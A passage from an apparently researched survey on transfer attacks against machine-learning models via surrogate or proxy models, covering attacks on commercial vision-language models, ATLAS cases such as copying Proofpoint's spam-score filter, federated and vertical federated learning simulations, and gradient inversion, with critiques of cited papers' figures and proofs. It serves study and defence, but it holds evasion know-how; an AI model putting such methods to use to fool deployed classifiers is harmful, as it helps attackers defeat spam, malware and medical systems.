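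The same paper tested the attack on individual encoders:

| Target's encoder | Success rate |
|---|---|
| CLIP | 82% |
| EVA-CLIP, a relative of CLIP | 52% |
| SigLIP | 45% |
| InternViT | 39% |

The paper presents these rounded figures as preliminary. The encoders differ in design and size as well as training data, so the figures can't show how much of the fall comes from the data. They suggest that success against a commercial model depends heavily on how closely its encoder resembles CLIP, and the model's maker may not disclose this.

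Success rates on open models poorly predict success rates on commercial ones. *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) uses one version of CLIP as its surrogate, and two of its open targets, LLaVA and OpenFlamingo, contain that same version. Against those two, the attacker has white-box access to the image encoder. The paper also tests GPT-4o, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, where the attacker can't be sure the encoder is the same.

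The difference between the low rates Mao and colleagues found in 2022 and the high ones from 2025 and 2026 probably has several causes. Their surrogate models for object recognition were trained on about 4,000 pictures of ten kinds of object, apart from any pretraining, while CLIP learned from hundreds of millions of captioned pictures covering almost every subject. The newer attacks also target the encoder's embeddings instead of a final label, so the label set hardly matters.

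A larger budget is a less likely cause. *GeoThreat* (2026), which attacks how models including GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash interpret satellite and aerial pictures, uses the common limit of 16/255, about two thirds of what Mao and colleagues allowed. Altered pictures can still look odd. In *Towards Highly Transferable Vision-Language Attack via Semantic-Augmented Dynamic Contrastive Interaction* (2026), one commercial model's reply mentions a "swirling, dream-like filter".

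Laboratory tests can also overstate an attack's effectiveness for reasons unrelated to the surrogate. *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks* examined query-based attacks, for which researchers had reported success rates above 95% with fewer than 1,000 queries. Such attacks were less effective when run directly against cloud services, and the paper attributes the difference to several common mistakes in earlier tests.

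None of these results shows that an attack works without data overlap. The attackers didn't have the target's training data, but CLIP and the commercial models may well have been trained on many of the same web pages. The training data may also include the test pictures, since researchers often take them from public collections such as MS-COCO. Only the companies could measure the overlap, and they don't publish the data needed to do so.

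The attacks matter to the hospital if it stops training its own classifier and asks a rented vision-language model to grade pain. Its private photographs would then no longer be part of what the attacker has to imitate. The attacker could also rent the same model and try out altered photographs on it, although they would still have to guess the hospital's exact instructions to the model. (Researchers have used transfer from public models against the safety training of commercial ones as well, which is a separate subject.)

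### Recorded cases with a copied model

MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, runs ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems. ATLAS uses the term "proxy models" for surrogates. MITRE D3FEND's *Create Proxy AI Model* lists representative data, the target's answers and available pretrained models as sources for a proxy model, all of which appeared in the earlier experiments.

The best-documented case involves an email filter made by the security company Proofpoint. The filter added a header to each email showing details of its spam score. An attacker could collect these scores and build a "copy-cat" model from them, according to NVD's *CVE-2019-20634 Detail*, the entry in the US government's database of software flaws.

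PromptRiskDB, a third-party site that reproduces ATLAS cases, describes how researchers did this. The filter's scores were mostly between 1 and 999, with higher scores for safer emails. The researchers trained a small neural network to predict the score from the words in an email, ignoring their order. They then searched this copy of the filter for influential words. "Calculation", "asset" and "tyson" raised the score, while "software", "99" and "unsub" lowered it. They used these findings to write malicious emails that scored well on the real filter.

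The researchers therefore got their labels from the target and didn't need Proofpoint's training emails. Sending mail to a customer could be enough to collect scores. If the address didn't exist, the customer's mail server might return the message to the sender with the header still attached.

In its *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020), Proofpoint disputed how much the attack could achieve. It said the copied score was an interim one that the product didn't use directly to block spam and didn't use at all to detect viruses. Proofpoint also updated its spam rules every five minutes, and most customers had a second engine that adjusted its scoring for each recipient. The company rated the severity as low, at 3.7 out of 10.

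Proofpoint had an obvious interest in a low rating, but its objection is reasonable, because a good score from one component doesn't prove that the email reached anyone's inbox. But the company's own severity assessment lists the flaw as confirmed and the exploit as functional. Proofpoint recommended rejecting mail for non-existent addresses and, optionally, no longer adding the header. Both fixes limit access to the model's output, because the attack never depended on access to the training data.

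Three other cases used a proxy model:

- **Antimalware software.** Researchers altered malware files until a proxy no longer detected them, and most of the files then got past the real product, as PromptRiskDB recounts. They worked for Kaspersky, which made the product, and had labelled their own collection of files by scanning it with the target.
- **Translation services.** The *Case Studies Page* of ATLAS's forerunner lists an attack on Google Translate, Bing Translator and Systran. The researchers trained their copy on translations that they got from the services.
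- **A spyware detector.** The testers trained a proxy on network traffic that they had acquired separately. They then deleted fields that spyware seldom uses from the headers of their data packets, and the real detector passed the packets as harmless with over 80% confidence, according to PromptRiskDB.

In three of the four cases, including Proofpoint's, the labels came from the target itself. Only the spyware test relied on separate data, and its alteration was so simple that a knowledgeable attacker might have thought of it without a proxy.

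In a fifth case, a test on a Microsoft Azure service, the attacking team obtained both the target model and its data, according to PromptRiskDB. They could therefore optimise their inputs on the model itself and did not need a surrogate. This fits the practitioners' survey, where outsiders who could reach the training data could usually reach other parts of the system too.

These cases are too few to estimate how common such attacks are. Trend Micro, a security company that contributed one of the case studies, counted only 31 accepted since 2020. The proxy cases all come from researchers who wanted to show that an attack was possible. Researchers seldom submit failed attempts, and criminals who succeed have good reason to keep quiet.

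### What attackers are seen to do

Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argue in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* that real attackers mostly guess. The group included people from Meta, Norton and the security firm Robust Intelligence. They searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures, and found no incident that involved adversarial examples or gradients.

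Apruzzese and colleagues then asked a security company for data from its deep-learning detector for phishing web pages. In July 2022 alone, the detector gave uncertain results for some 9,000 phishing pages, which experts had to check by hand. The researchers found that the vast majority looked unlike anything in the detector's training set. In a small subset of the rest, the fraudsters had used decades-old tricks.

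This sample contains only pages that the detector was unsure about. Transfer attacks are meant to cause confident mistakes, and the experts would never have seen a page that the detector confidently passed as harmless. The sample therefore shows that simple tricks are common but can't rule out more sophisticated attacks.

The results of a 2021 contest support the view that expertise can replace a surrogate. Teams competed to get phishing pages past a hidden detector with as few queries as possible. The winning team needed 320 queries and the third-placed team 608, and both relied only on what they knew about phishing. Query counts leave out the time people spend on an attack, and the winning team was the last to submit, while the third-placed team was the first.

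The design of Facebook's spam filter is another reason attackers may not bother with gradients. The filter has several layers that combine machine learning with other methods. The first layers block attempts to send large numbers of test posts, and few posts reach the deep-learning models at the bottom. The response can be delayed and reflects several layers at once, so a spammer may not learn which layer caught the post. A surrogate of one model would help only against that model's layer.

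Apruzzese and colleagues call a system "invisible" if the people subject to it may not know whether, when, or why it has reacted. The hospital's pain classifier is close to invisible in this sense, so a surrogate would be more useful to an attacker there than to a spammer.

Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, said in 2022 that the expensive part of such an attack is building a tool that produces varied attacks without a recognisable signature, not the optimisation. Among 88 papers on attacks and defences from leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021, only three gave a cost in money, and none counted human effort.

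More recent papers repeat the argument but add no new observations of attackers. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) applies it to systems that detect network intrusions. Outsiders can't normally query these systems, and the features of network traffic constrain one another, so an attacker can't change them freely. According to the paper, blind changes, which need no knowledge of the model, are the most practical attack.

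*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) takes the objection into account by also considering an attacker who makes random changes and keeps the best, much as Mao and colleagues did with noise. This attacker doesn't use gradients but still needs a surrogate model to compare the candidates.

Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge that they have not settled whether real attackers compute gradients, and their conference slides end with "We cannot prove it (yet)". This is hard to establish partly because a successful attack may leave no obvious sign. At the hospital, it would leave a photograph of a face and a high pain grade, and staff would have no reason to report either.

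## Simulations with data held by many parties

In most of the earlier examples, one organisation held all the training data, so a thief would have had to break into only one place. In federated learning, no single party holds all the data, not even the server. If the hospital trains its pain classifier with twenty others, a thief would have to break into all 21 hospitals to get the full training set.

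When hospitals train a model together, a dishonest one already has part of the real training data. If it behaves well until training ends, checks for harmful updates won't find anything.

A malicious client's share of the training data helps it less if it can also read the shared model, because it then has little need for a surrogate. Researchers have tested both cases, but only by dividing a public dataset among simulated clients.

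### Surrogates trained on a few clients' data

Li and colleagues, in *Towards Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Federated Learning*, assumed that clients can't read the model. They split CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images evenly among 100 clients, 500 each. They trained the target, a ResNet-50, by federated averaging with ten clients per round until it reached 90% accuracy. The attacker trained a surrogate on the pooled images of some clients and used projected gradient descent for the attack, with ten steps and ε = 8/255.

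| Clients whose pictures the attacker has | How the attacker trains the surrogate | Transfer rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Centrally | About 3% |
| 1 | Centrally, with augmentation and pretraining | 36% |
| 2 | Centrally, with augmentation and pretraining | 48% |
| 20 | Centrally | About 90% |
| 100 | Centrally | 71.9% |
| 100 | In federated fashion | Up to 99% |

"Centrally" means the ordinary way, with all the pictures in one place. Augmentation adds randomly altered copies of the training pictures, and the pretrained surrogates started from a public ImageNet network. Together, augmentation and pretraining made a single client's 500 pictures about twelve times as effective. Some of that gain comes from ImageNet, which an attacker can use without joining the training.

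The transfer rate excludes clean pictures that the surrogate misclassifies. A surrogate trained on 500 pictures probably misclassifies many, so its 36% covers a smaller group of pictures than the 71.9% does.

Li and colleagues give inconsistent figures for how many clients an attacker needs to reach a transfer rate of 80%. Their abstract gives 3% of clients. Their introduction gives 7% with augmentation, or 5% with the stronger AutoAttack, which reaches a rate of 81%. The results section gives three clients with AutoAttack, and seven to ten with augmentation and pretraining. The figure for 20 clients is also uncertain, because a table in the appendix lists only 83.9% for 30 clients. In all versions, the transfer rate rises steeply over the first few clients and peaks well before the attacker has every client's data.

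An attacker who can query the target could instead have it label the same number of pictures. Surrogates trained on those labels did slightly better than the basic central surrogates, but worse than surrogates trained with federated learning on the clients' own data.

### Why more data did not always help

Surprisingly, pictures from 20 clients work better than pictures from all 100. Li and colleagues suggest that more pictures help at first, because a surrogate trained on very little data is inaccurate and its decision boundary is far from the target's, but that they add little once the surrogate is about as accurate as the target. The remaining difference, they suggest, is between a model trained in one place and a model averaged from many.

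To test this, they divided the attacker's pictures among simulated clients and trained the surrogate by federated averaging too. The peak disappeared, and the transfer rate kept rising to 99%. The attacker didn't need to know how the real clients' data was divided. Over four repeats, surrogates that used the true division did no better than those that used a random one (p = 0.393).

The test supports their explanation, but it changed the training settings as well as the averaging. The central models used momentum and a learning rate of 0.01, while the federated ones used no momentum and a rate of 0.1. A federated surrogate therefore also matched the target's training settings, which a real attacker might not know.

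Federated surrogates also did better against targets they didn't resemble. Their adversarial examples fooled a centrally trained ResNet-50 97.7% of the time, compared with 91.5% for those from a central surrogate. On a 200-class version of ImageNet, the figures were 86.7% and 83.1%. Federated surrogates seem to produce adversarial examples that transfer well in general, so resemblance to the target can't fully explain their success.

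The peak may also be specific to large networks. With a small convolutional network, attacks from central surrogates transferred more often when the surrogates were trained on everyone's pictures (56.6%) than on 20 clients' pictures (50%).

### Fresh pictures instead of clients' pictures

Much of the concern about dishonest clients rests on the claim that their actual training examples are better for training surrogates than similar examples. Li and colleagues report that surrogates trained on clients' pictures did better than those trained on other pictures from the same distribution. This agrees with the experiments on centrally trained models, where overlap with the target's training data often helped.

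However, they show the gap only in a chart and don't explain where the fresh pictures came from. The 100 clients had already used all of CIFAR-10's training pictures. If the fresh ones came from the test set, for example, the surrogate might have trained on the same pictures that the attack later altered.

They also tried surrogates trained on CIFAR-100, which transferred poorly. CIFAR-100 is similar in style to CIFAR-10 but has different classes, so these surrogates had neither the target's examples nor its label set. An outsider who collected new pictures of CIFAR-10's own ten classes would be in a much better position. Jalwana and colleagues tested something closer to that case when they used scraped pictures to attack ImageNet classifiers.

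### More clients, uneven data and averaging

Real clients rarely have the same mix of data. A children's hospital and a cancer centre see different patients and probably different levels of pain. Li and colleagues varied how they divided CIFAR-10 and measured how the transfer rate changed. The table gives rank correlations, which are positive if the transfer rate tends to rise with the quantity in the first column.

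| What increases | ResNet-50 | Small network |
|---|---|---|
| Number of clients that share the data | −0.63 | −0.83 |
| Similarity of the clients' class mixtures | 0.59 | 0.07 |
| Maximum number of classes per client (100 clients) | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| Variation in how many pictures each client has | −0.44 | 0.05 |
| Number of clients averaged in each round | −0.79 | −0.83 |

Attacks transferred less well when the data was split among more clients, when each client had fewer classes, and when the server averaged more clients per round. The first two results held only for the ResNet-50. Li and colleagues advise developers to average more clients in each round.

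All of these figures come from a surrogate trained centrally on the full dataset, so the tests measure how far federated training moves the target away from a centrally trained model. An attacker with only one client's lopsided share of the data could do much worse. For example, a hospital that sees almost no patients in severe pain would struggle to train a surrogate that recognises it. Only the averaging test also tried a more limited attacker, who had 30 clients' pictures, and the correlations were similar (−0.71 and −0.77).

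The advice on averaging also has a weakness. Averaging works by making the target unlike a centrally trained surrogate, and an attacker can undo at least part of this difference by training the surrogate with federated learning.

Li and colleagues also conclude that federated models are more robust than central ones of equal accuracy. Under white-box attack, a ResNet-50 hardened by federated adversarial training kept 36.4% accuracy, compared with 23.3% for a central one. But they had stopped the central model early to match the accuracies, which a developer who could train centrally would have no reason to do. When both trained for longer, the central model was more accurate on clean images and kept 46.1% accuracy under attack, compared with 39.1% for the federated model.

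### A theorem about floors

Li and colleagues also offer a proof. They measure transfer by $R$, the alignment between the two models' gradients, which can't exceed 1. For a class of simple models, they derive a lower limit on its average value:

$$\mathbb{E}[R] \ge \frac{2\mu(\gamma+T-1)\,\|\theta_\star\|^2}{4(B+C)\kappa+\mu^2\gamma\kappa\,\mathbb{E}\|\theta_1-\theta_\star\|^2}$$

$T$ is the number of training steps, $\theta_\star$ is the best parameters for a central model, and $\theta_1$ is the parameters after one step. $B$ grows as the clients' data becomes more uneven and as they take more local steps between averages. $C$ equals $4E^2G^2/K$, where $E$ is the number of local steps, $G$ is an upper bound on the size of the gradients, and $K$ is the number of clients averaged. The other symbols are positive constants.

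With several local steps, the lower bound on alignment is smaller for a federated target than for a central one, and it shrinks further as the data becomes more uneven. Li and colleagues conclude that attacks transfer less well to federated models. That doesn't follow, because a smaller lower bound doesn't imply a smaller value. If the alignment is at least 0.3 for a federated target and at least 0.5 for a central one, the true values could still be 0.9 and 0.6. To prove the claim, they would need an upper bound for the federated target that is below a lower bound for the central one.

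The floor itself is also wrong. It grows in proportion to $T$, so it exceeds 1 after enough training steps, but $R$ can't exceed 1. The error seems to come from a step in the proof that requires the federated model's excess loss to be at least as large as the product of the lengths of the two parameter vectors. This requirement fails as training succeeds, because the excess loss shrinks towards zero while the product doesn't.

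The formula also conflicts with the experiments. In the formula, averaging more clients makes $C$ smaller, which raises the floor, but in the simulations it lowered the transfer rate. Li and colleagues explain the averaging result with a separate theorem that averaging the outputs of $n$ independently trained models divides the part of their error due to chance by $n$. Federated learning averages parameters instead of outputs, and its clients start every round from the same model, so they aren't independent. The simulations are better evidence than either theorem.

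### When clients can read the shared model

A client who can open the model file the server sends has the target's parameters and can attack the target directly. Kim, Madaan and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing Internal Evasion Attacks in Federated Learning*, study these attacks between clients and whether giving each client a slightly different model would help defend against them.

The experiments divided three datasets unevenly among 40 clients and compared three ways of training: a single model shared by all clients, a separate model trained by each client on its own data, and personalised federated learning, in which the clients jointly train three shared component models and each client combines them with its own weights. The attack took ten steps, with an $\ell_2$ budget of 4.5. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that is about 21 grey levels per pixel when spread evenly over a CIFAR-10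 picture.

The table gives the average accuracy of the clients' models on CIFAR-10.

| Training | Clean pictures | Attacked by another client | Attacked by an outsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| One shared model | 93% | 0% | 2% |
| Separate models | 38% | 33% | 38% |
| Personalised models | 76% | 13% | 21% |
| One shared model, hardened | 80% | 30% | 77% |
| Separate models, hardened | 30% | 28% | 28% |
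| Personalised models, hardened | 66% | 48% | 62% |

Clients with separate models were hard to attack, but their models were so inaccurate that there was little reason to attack them. Without hardening, personalised models were not a very good compromise, because another client could still cut their accuracy from 76% to 13%.

Adversarial training made the shared model almost immune to the outsider but left it exposed to fellow clients, who attack the hardened parameters directly. Combining adversarial training with personalised models worked best against other clients. It gave 48% accuracy under attack, compared with 30% for the shared model, but lowered accuracy on clean pictures by 14 points. On CelebA, a set of celebrity faces, the same combination raised accuracy under attack from 18% to 35% with no loss on clean pictures.

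The outsider in these tests seems to have had all 40 clients' data, because Kim and colleagues made the outsider's surrogate by running federated averaging again with a different random seed. This is the shared-data assumption again. The hardened model's near-immunity may also depend on the outsider's surrogate not being hardened.

The accuracy figures mix the effect of the attack with the effect of a change in classes. A client's clean accuracy comes from its own pictures, but the attacked pictures come from the attacker's collection, which has a different mixture of classes. A model that has rarely seen those classes would get many of the pictures wrong even without an attack.

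An attacker also knows most of another client's personalised model. Every client receives all three components, so the attacker lacks only the model's three weights, which add up to 1. The attacker could try several combinations of weights, or look for a change that fools all three components at once. Kim and colleagues tested something close to this by averaging the changes made by up to three cooperating clients. This made the attacks more successful against ordinary personalised models, but not much more so against hardened ones.

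A simpler way to make models differ is for each client to train the shared model further on its own data. This made clients steadily harder to attack, but their accuracy eventually fell as they overfitted.

Former clients may still have an old copy of the model. Li and colleagues attacked a federated model using copies saved after 20, 40 and 60 of about 75 training rounds. The transfer rates were 90.0%, 91.5% and 94.7%, compared with 57.7% for a surrogate trained on 10% of the clients' data. If a hospital leaves the project a few months before the classifier is finished, its old model file is probably more useful to an attacker than its photographs.

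### Uneven data without protection

Xiong and colleagues also let the attacker use a local copy of the model. Their clients trained with FedProx, a variant of federated averaging that keeps each client's model from drifting too far from the shared one. The simulations used 10 or 100 clients, two architectures and two datasets, CIFAR-10 and SVHN (house numbers). Each attack ran for 100 steps with ε at 8/255.

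Without hardening, the models' accuracy under attack was below 1% in every case, whether the data was split evenly or unevenly among clients, compared with 76% to 98% on clean pictures. Uneven data gave no visible protection here, probably because all clients restart from the same shared model each round and do only a little local training, so their models have little chance to diverge.

Yet Xiong and colleagues also report that the transferability gap, the difference between the attacker's loss and the victim's loss on the same altered picture, tends to be larger when the attacker's and victim's class distributions differ more. The rank correlations are above 0.4 on one dataset and 0.5 on the other. The two results are compatible because the gap can grow a good deal before any attack fails. If the loss is 12 for the attacker's model and 7 for the victim's, the gap is 5, but the victim's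 model still gives the correct class a probability of less than 0.1%.

The definition also counts a picture that fools neither model as highly transferable, because both models have a low loss on it and the gap between their losses is small.

Their theorem is meant to explain the correlation by limiting the gap in terms of the two class distributions, $p_V$ for the victim and $p_A$ for the attacker. As printed, it contains the term

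$$\left\|\sum_{c=1}^{C}\left(p_V(c)-p_A(c)\right)\right\|$$

Each distribution adds up to 1, so the differences between them always sum to zero. Suppose 60%, 30% and 10% of one hospital's patients have mild, moderate and severe pain, and the figures at another hospital are 10%, 30% and 60%. The differences are 50, 0 and −50 percentage points, which cancel. The experiment instead uses the L1 distance, $\sum_c |p_V(c)-p_A(c)|$, which adds up the sizes of the differences and gives 1.0 for these two hospitals.

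The printed theorem then adds a second term, but the proof multiplies the two terms. Multiplying them makes the whole bound zero, so all clients would have to suffer exactly the same loss, which the experiment contradicts. The error seems to arise because the proof uses a single gradient for all classes and takes it outside the sum. Xiong and colleagues probably intended a version with the L1 distance, but that would still be only an upper bound. It could show that similar clients are exposed to each other's attacks, but not that different clients are safe.

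Uneven data also made hardening less effective. On CIFAR-10, a VGG-11 network hardened with federated adversarial training had 81.6% accuracy under one of the attacks when the data was even and 47.5% when it was uneven, while clean accuracy fell by only 7 points. Xiong and colleagues add a filter that splits each picture into components and learns which ones to weaken. The filter raised accuracy under attack to 83.3% with even data and 52.6% with uneven data. Differences between clients may therefore be a disadvantage for a developer who plans to harden the model.

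### What the protections hide

Users who help train a model through a phone app may never see the model file. Li and colleagues give the example of Gboard, Google's phone keyboard, which learns from many users' typing to predict the next word. The app encloses the model and encrypts its messages, so to get the model a user would have to break into the app or intercept and decrypt its traffic. They argue that joining honestly and training a surrogate is much easier, but they didn't test how hard the break-in would be.

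The enclosed model still runs on the attacker's own phone, which gives them ways to inspect it that users of a remote service don't have. Enclosing the model in an app also hides its parameters better than its behaviour, because the attacker can see what the keyboard predicts as often as they like, without anyone counting the queries.

Secure aggregation protects the updates that clients send by letting the server learn their sum without seeing any one of them. For each parameter, every pair of clients agrees on a secret random number, which one client adds to its update and the other subtracts. If two hospitals have updates of 3 and 5 for a parameter and their secret number is 40, they send 43 and −35, and the server learns only that the sum is 8.

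The sum of the clients' updates goes into the next shared model, which every client receives, so secure aggregation doesn't stop a client from attacking that model. With only two hospitals, it doesn't hide their updates from each other either, because each can subtract its own update from the sum. With 21 hospitals, the subtraction leaves only the combined update of the other 20.

Updates need protection because someone who sees one may be able to work out the training data behind it. This is called gradient inversion. The attacker starts from a random picture $x$, calculates the update that it would have caused, and adjusts the picture until this matches the update $g^*$ that the client really sent:

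$$\hat{x} = \arg\min_{x}\; d\left(\nabla_{\theta}L(\theta,x,y),\; g^{*}\right)$$

The function $d$ measures the distance between the two updates. As in an adversarial attack, the parameters stay fixed and the picture changes.

According to *Threats and Defenses in Federated Learning Life Cycle* (2024), early versions worked on single pictures and small batches but became less accurate when an update combined more than eight pictures, and a later method reached 48. *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) describes further extensions to large batches, updates collected over several rounds, and text.

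In *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, Valadi, Beerens and colleagues (2025) tested whether a server that follows the rules could reconstruct clients' pictures from their updates when given the correct labels. Reconstruction became harder as the image models and training methods came closer to those used in practice. They conclude that it is improbable in modern, performance-optimised systems, even when an update comes from a single picture.

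The researchers state that their conclusion doesn't cover servers that tamper with the model or attackers who already have a good idea of what the pictures look like. One earlier attack that used such knowledge reconstructed fairly large pictures from the updates of vision transformers. Several of the researchers also work for Scaleout Systems, which sells federated-learning software.

Valadi and colleagues describe a Swedish pilot in which two healthcare providers jointly trained models to predict which heart-failure patients would return to hospital. The Swedish privacy authority concluded that one provider's model weights might reveal patient information to the other, and the project was not extended. The pilot used tabular data, so the results on images don't settle whether the authority was right.

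Gradient inversion would be a roundabout way to get training data for a transfer attack. The server is usually the party best placed to try it, and it already has the model. A few reconstructed faces would seriously breach those patients' privacy but add little to an attacker's surrogate.

### Different information about the same people

So far, each client has held the same kind of data about different people. *Constructing Adversarial Examples for Vertical Federated Learning* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2024) calls this horizontal federated learning. In vertical federated learning, the clients hold different kinds of data about the same people. The hospital might have its patients' photographs and pain grades, while a pharmacy has their prescriptions and an insurer has their claims.

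Each of the $M$ parties runs its own part of the model, $f_m$, on its own information $x_m$. It sends the resulting numbers to a final part, $f_0$, which makes the prediction:

$$\hat{y} = f_0\left(f_1(x_1),\, f_2(x_2),\, \ldots,\, f_M(x_M)\right)$$

*Understanding Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Vertical Federated Learning* (2026) explains that all parties must take part in every prediction. A dishonest pharmacy therefore never has the whole model to study on its own.

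The usual measure of data overlap overstates the pharmacy's access. The pharmacy has records on every patient in the training set, which would normally count as 100% overlap, but it has only some of the features and usually lacks the labels. The attacker in *HASSLE* (2025), for instance, has some of the features and the identity of every training example, but not the labels.

Researchers disagree about how such an attacker could get labels. In Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), *Hijack Vertical Federated Learning Models As One Party*, the attacker either sees the model's probabilities or knows the true labels of a small group, such as 1% of the people. With the labels, the attacker trains a surrogate on only the features they hold. Qiu and colleagues leave out attackers who have neither, because such attackers couldn't carry out any of the paper's attacks.

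In *VTarbel*, Tan, Li and colleagues (2025) object that labels are valuable property that their owner never shares. Their attacker submits ordinary records, collects the predicted labels that the system returns to every party, and trains a surrogate on those. Papernot and colleagues used much the same solution against online services.

These attacks can do real damage. Qiu and colleagues report a success rate of almost 90% on a two-class model for an attacker with only 10% of the features. But the attacker also planted a pattern in the training data, so the result doesn't show what a surrogate could achieve alone. In *On the Inference (In-)Security of Vertical Federated Learning* by Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025), one party behaves honestly during training, then uses a surrogate of the other party's model to disturb its own contributions. This reduced the accuracy of the joint predictions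 by an average of 34.49%.

Huang and colleagues also propose a defence, in which the party that receives the predictions has a random sample of them recalculated using protected hardware. If more than 5.4% of predictions are false, the checks detect cheating with a probability of 99.99%. That works out to about 166 random checks. The same number of checks would find a single altered record among 10,000 less than 2% of the time, so a pharmacy that helped only a few customers would probably go undetected.

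An outsider who holds none of the features can attack the messages between the parties. Yao and colleagues study an attacker who intercepts and alters what some clients send. This attacker knows no part of the model, but has to submit the same person's record repeatedly and watch the answers. In *PRIVEE* (2025), the attacker is instead the party that owns the labels, and it tries to reconstruct the other parties' features from the model's outputs.

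A patient who can alter only a photograph would probably find a vertical model harder to fool. The pharmacy's and the insurer's records also influence the pain grade, and the patient can't change those records or see how much weight they have.

### A few hospitals or millions of phones

| | A few hospitals | Millions of phones |
|---|---|---|
| One client's share of the training data | 1% to 50%, for 2 to 100 clients of equal size | Almost none |
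| Labelled examples on one client | Often thousands | Perhaps dozens |
| Shared model | Usually a file on the hospital's own computers | Inside an app |
| How to join | By contract, under the hospital's own name | By installing the app |

Li and colleagues also ran some tests with fewer clients, a setting closer to a group of hospitals. With ten clients, a surrogate trained on one client's pictures gave a transfer rate of over 60%, and using two clients' pictures raised it to 90%. With 30 clients, pictures from three gave over 70% and pictures from five gave 90%. A hospital in a small group would therefore have enough data to train a fairly good surrogate, at least if its patients resembled those of the other hospitals.

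A hospital that helps to train a classifier would seldom need a surrogate model to attack it, because the hospital normally wants to use the classifier and so has a copy. The hospital itself has little reason to fool its own pain classifier, but an employee who can copy the file could sell it to a gang that resells prescription drugs. Keeping the other hospitals' photographs secret wouldn't prevent this.

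Phones are different because each client's share is so small. One percent of clients is a single client in the simulations but 10 million phones in an app with a billion users. Xiong and colleagues raise this objection to poisoning studies, many of which let the attacker control 10% to 25% of clients. The objection applies equally to the percentages reported by Li and colleagues.

The number of examples is probably a better guide than the share of clients. A surrogate trained on 500 pictures from one phone is the same whether the target learned from 99 other phones or from a million. But a target trained on data from a million phones will have learned very few chance features of any one phone's examples, and in the linear example those features were the only advantage of having the target's own data. The phone's owner could do about as well with 500 new pictures from the same source, without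 joining the training.

None of this protects an app once someone has extracted its model. Extracting it from one phone is enough, because every other user relies on the same parameters.
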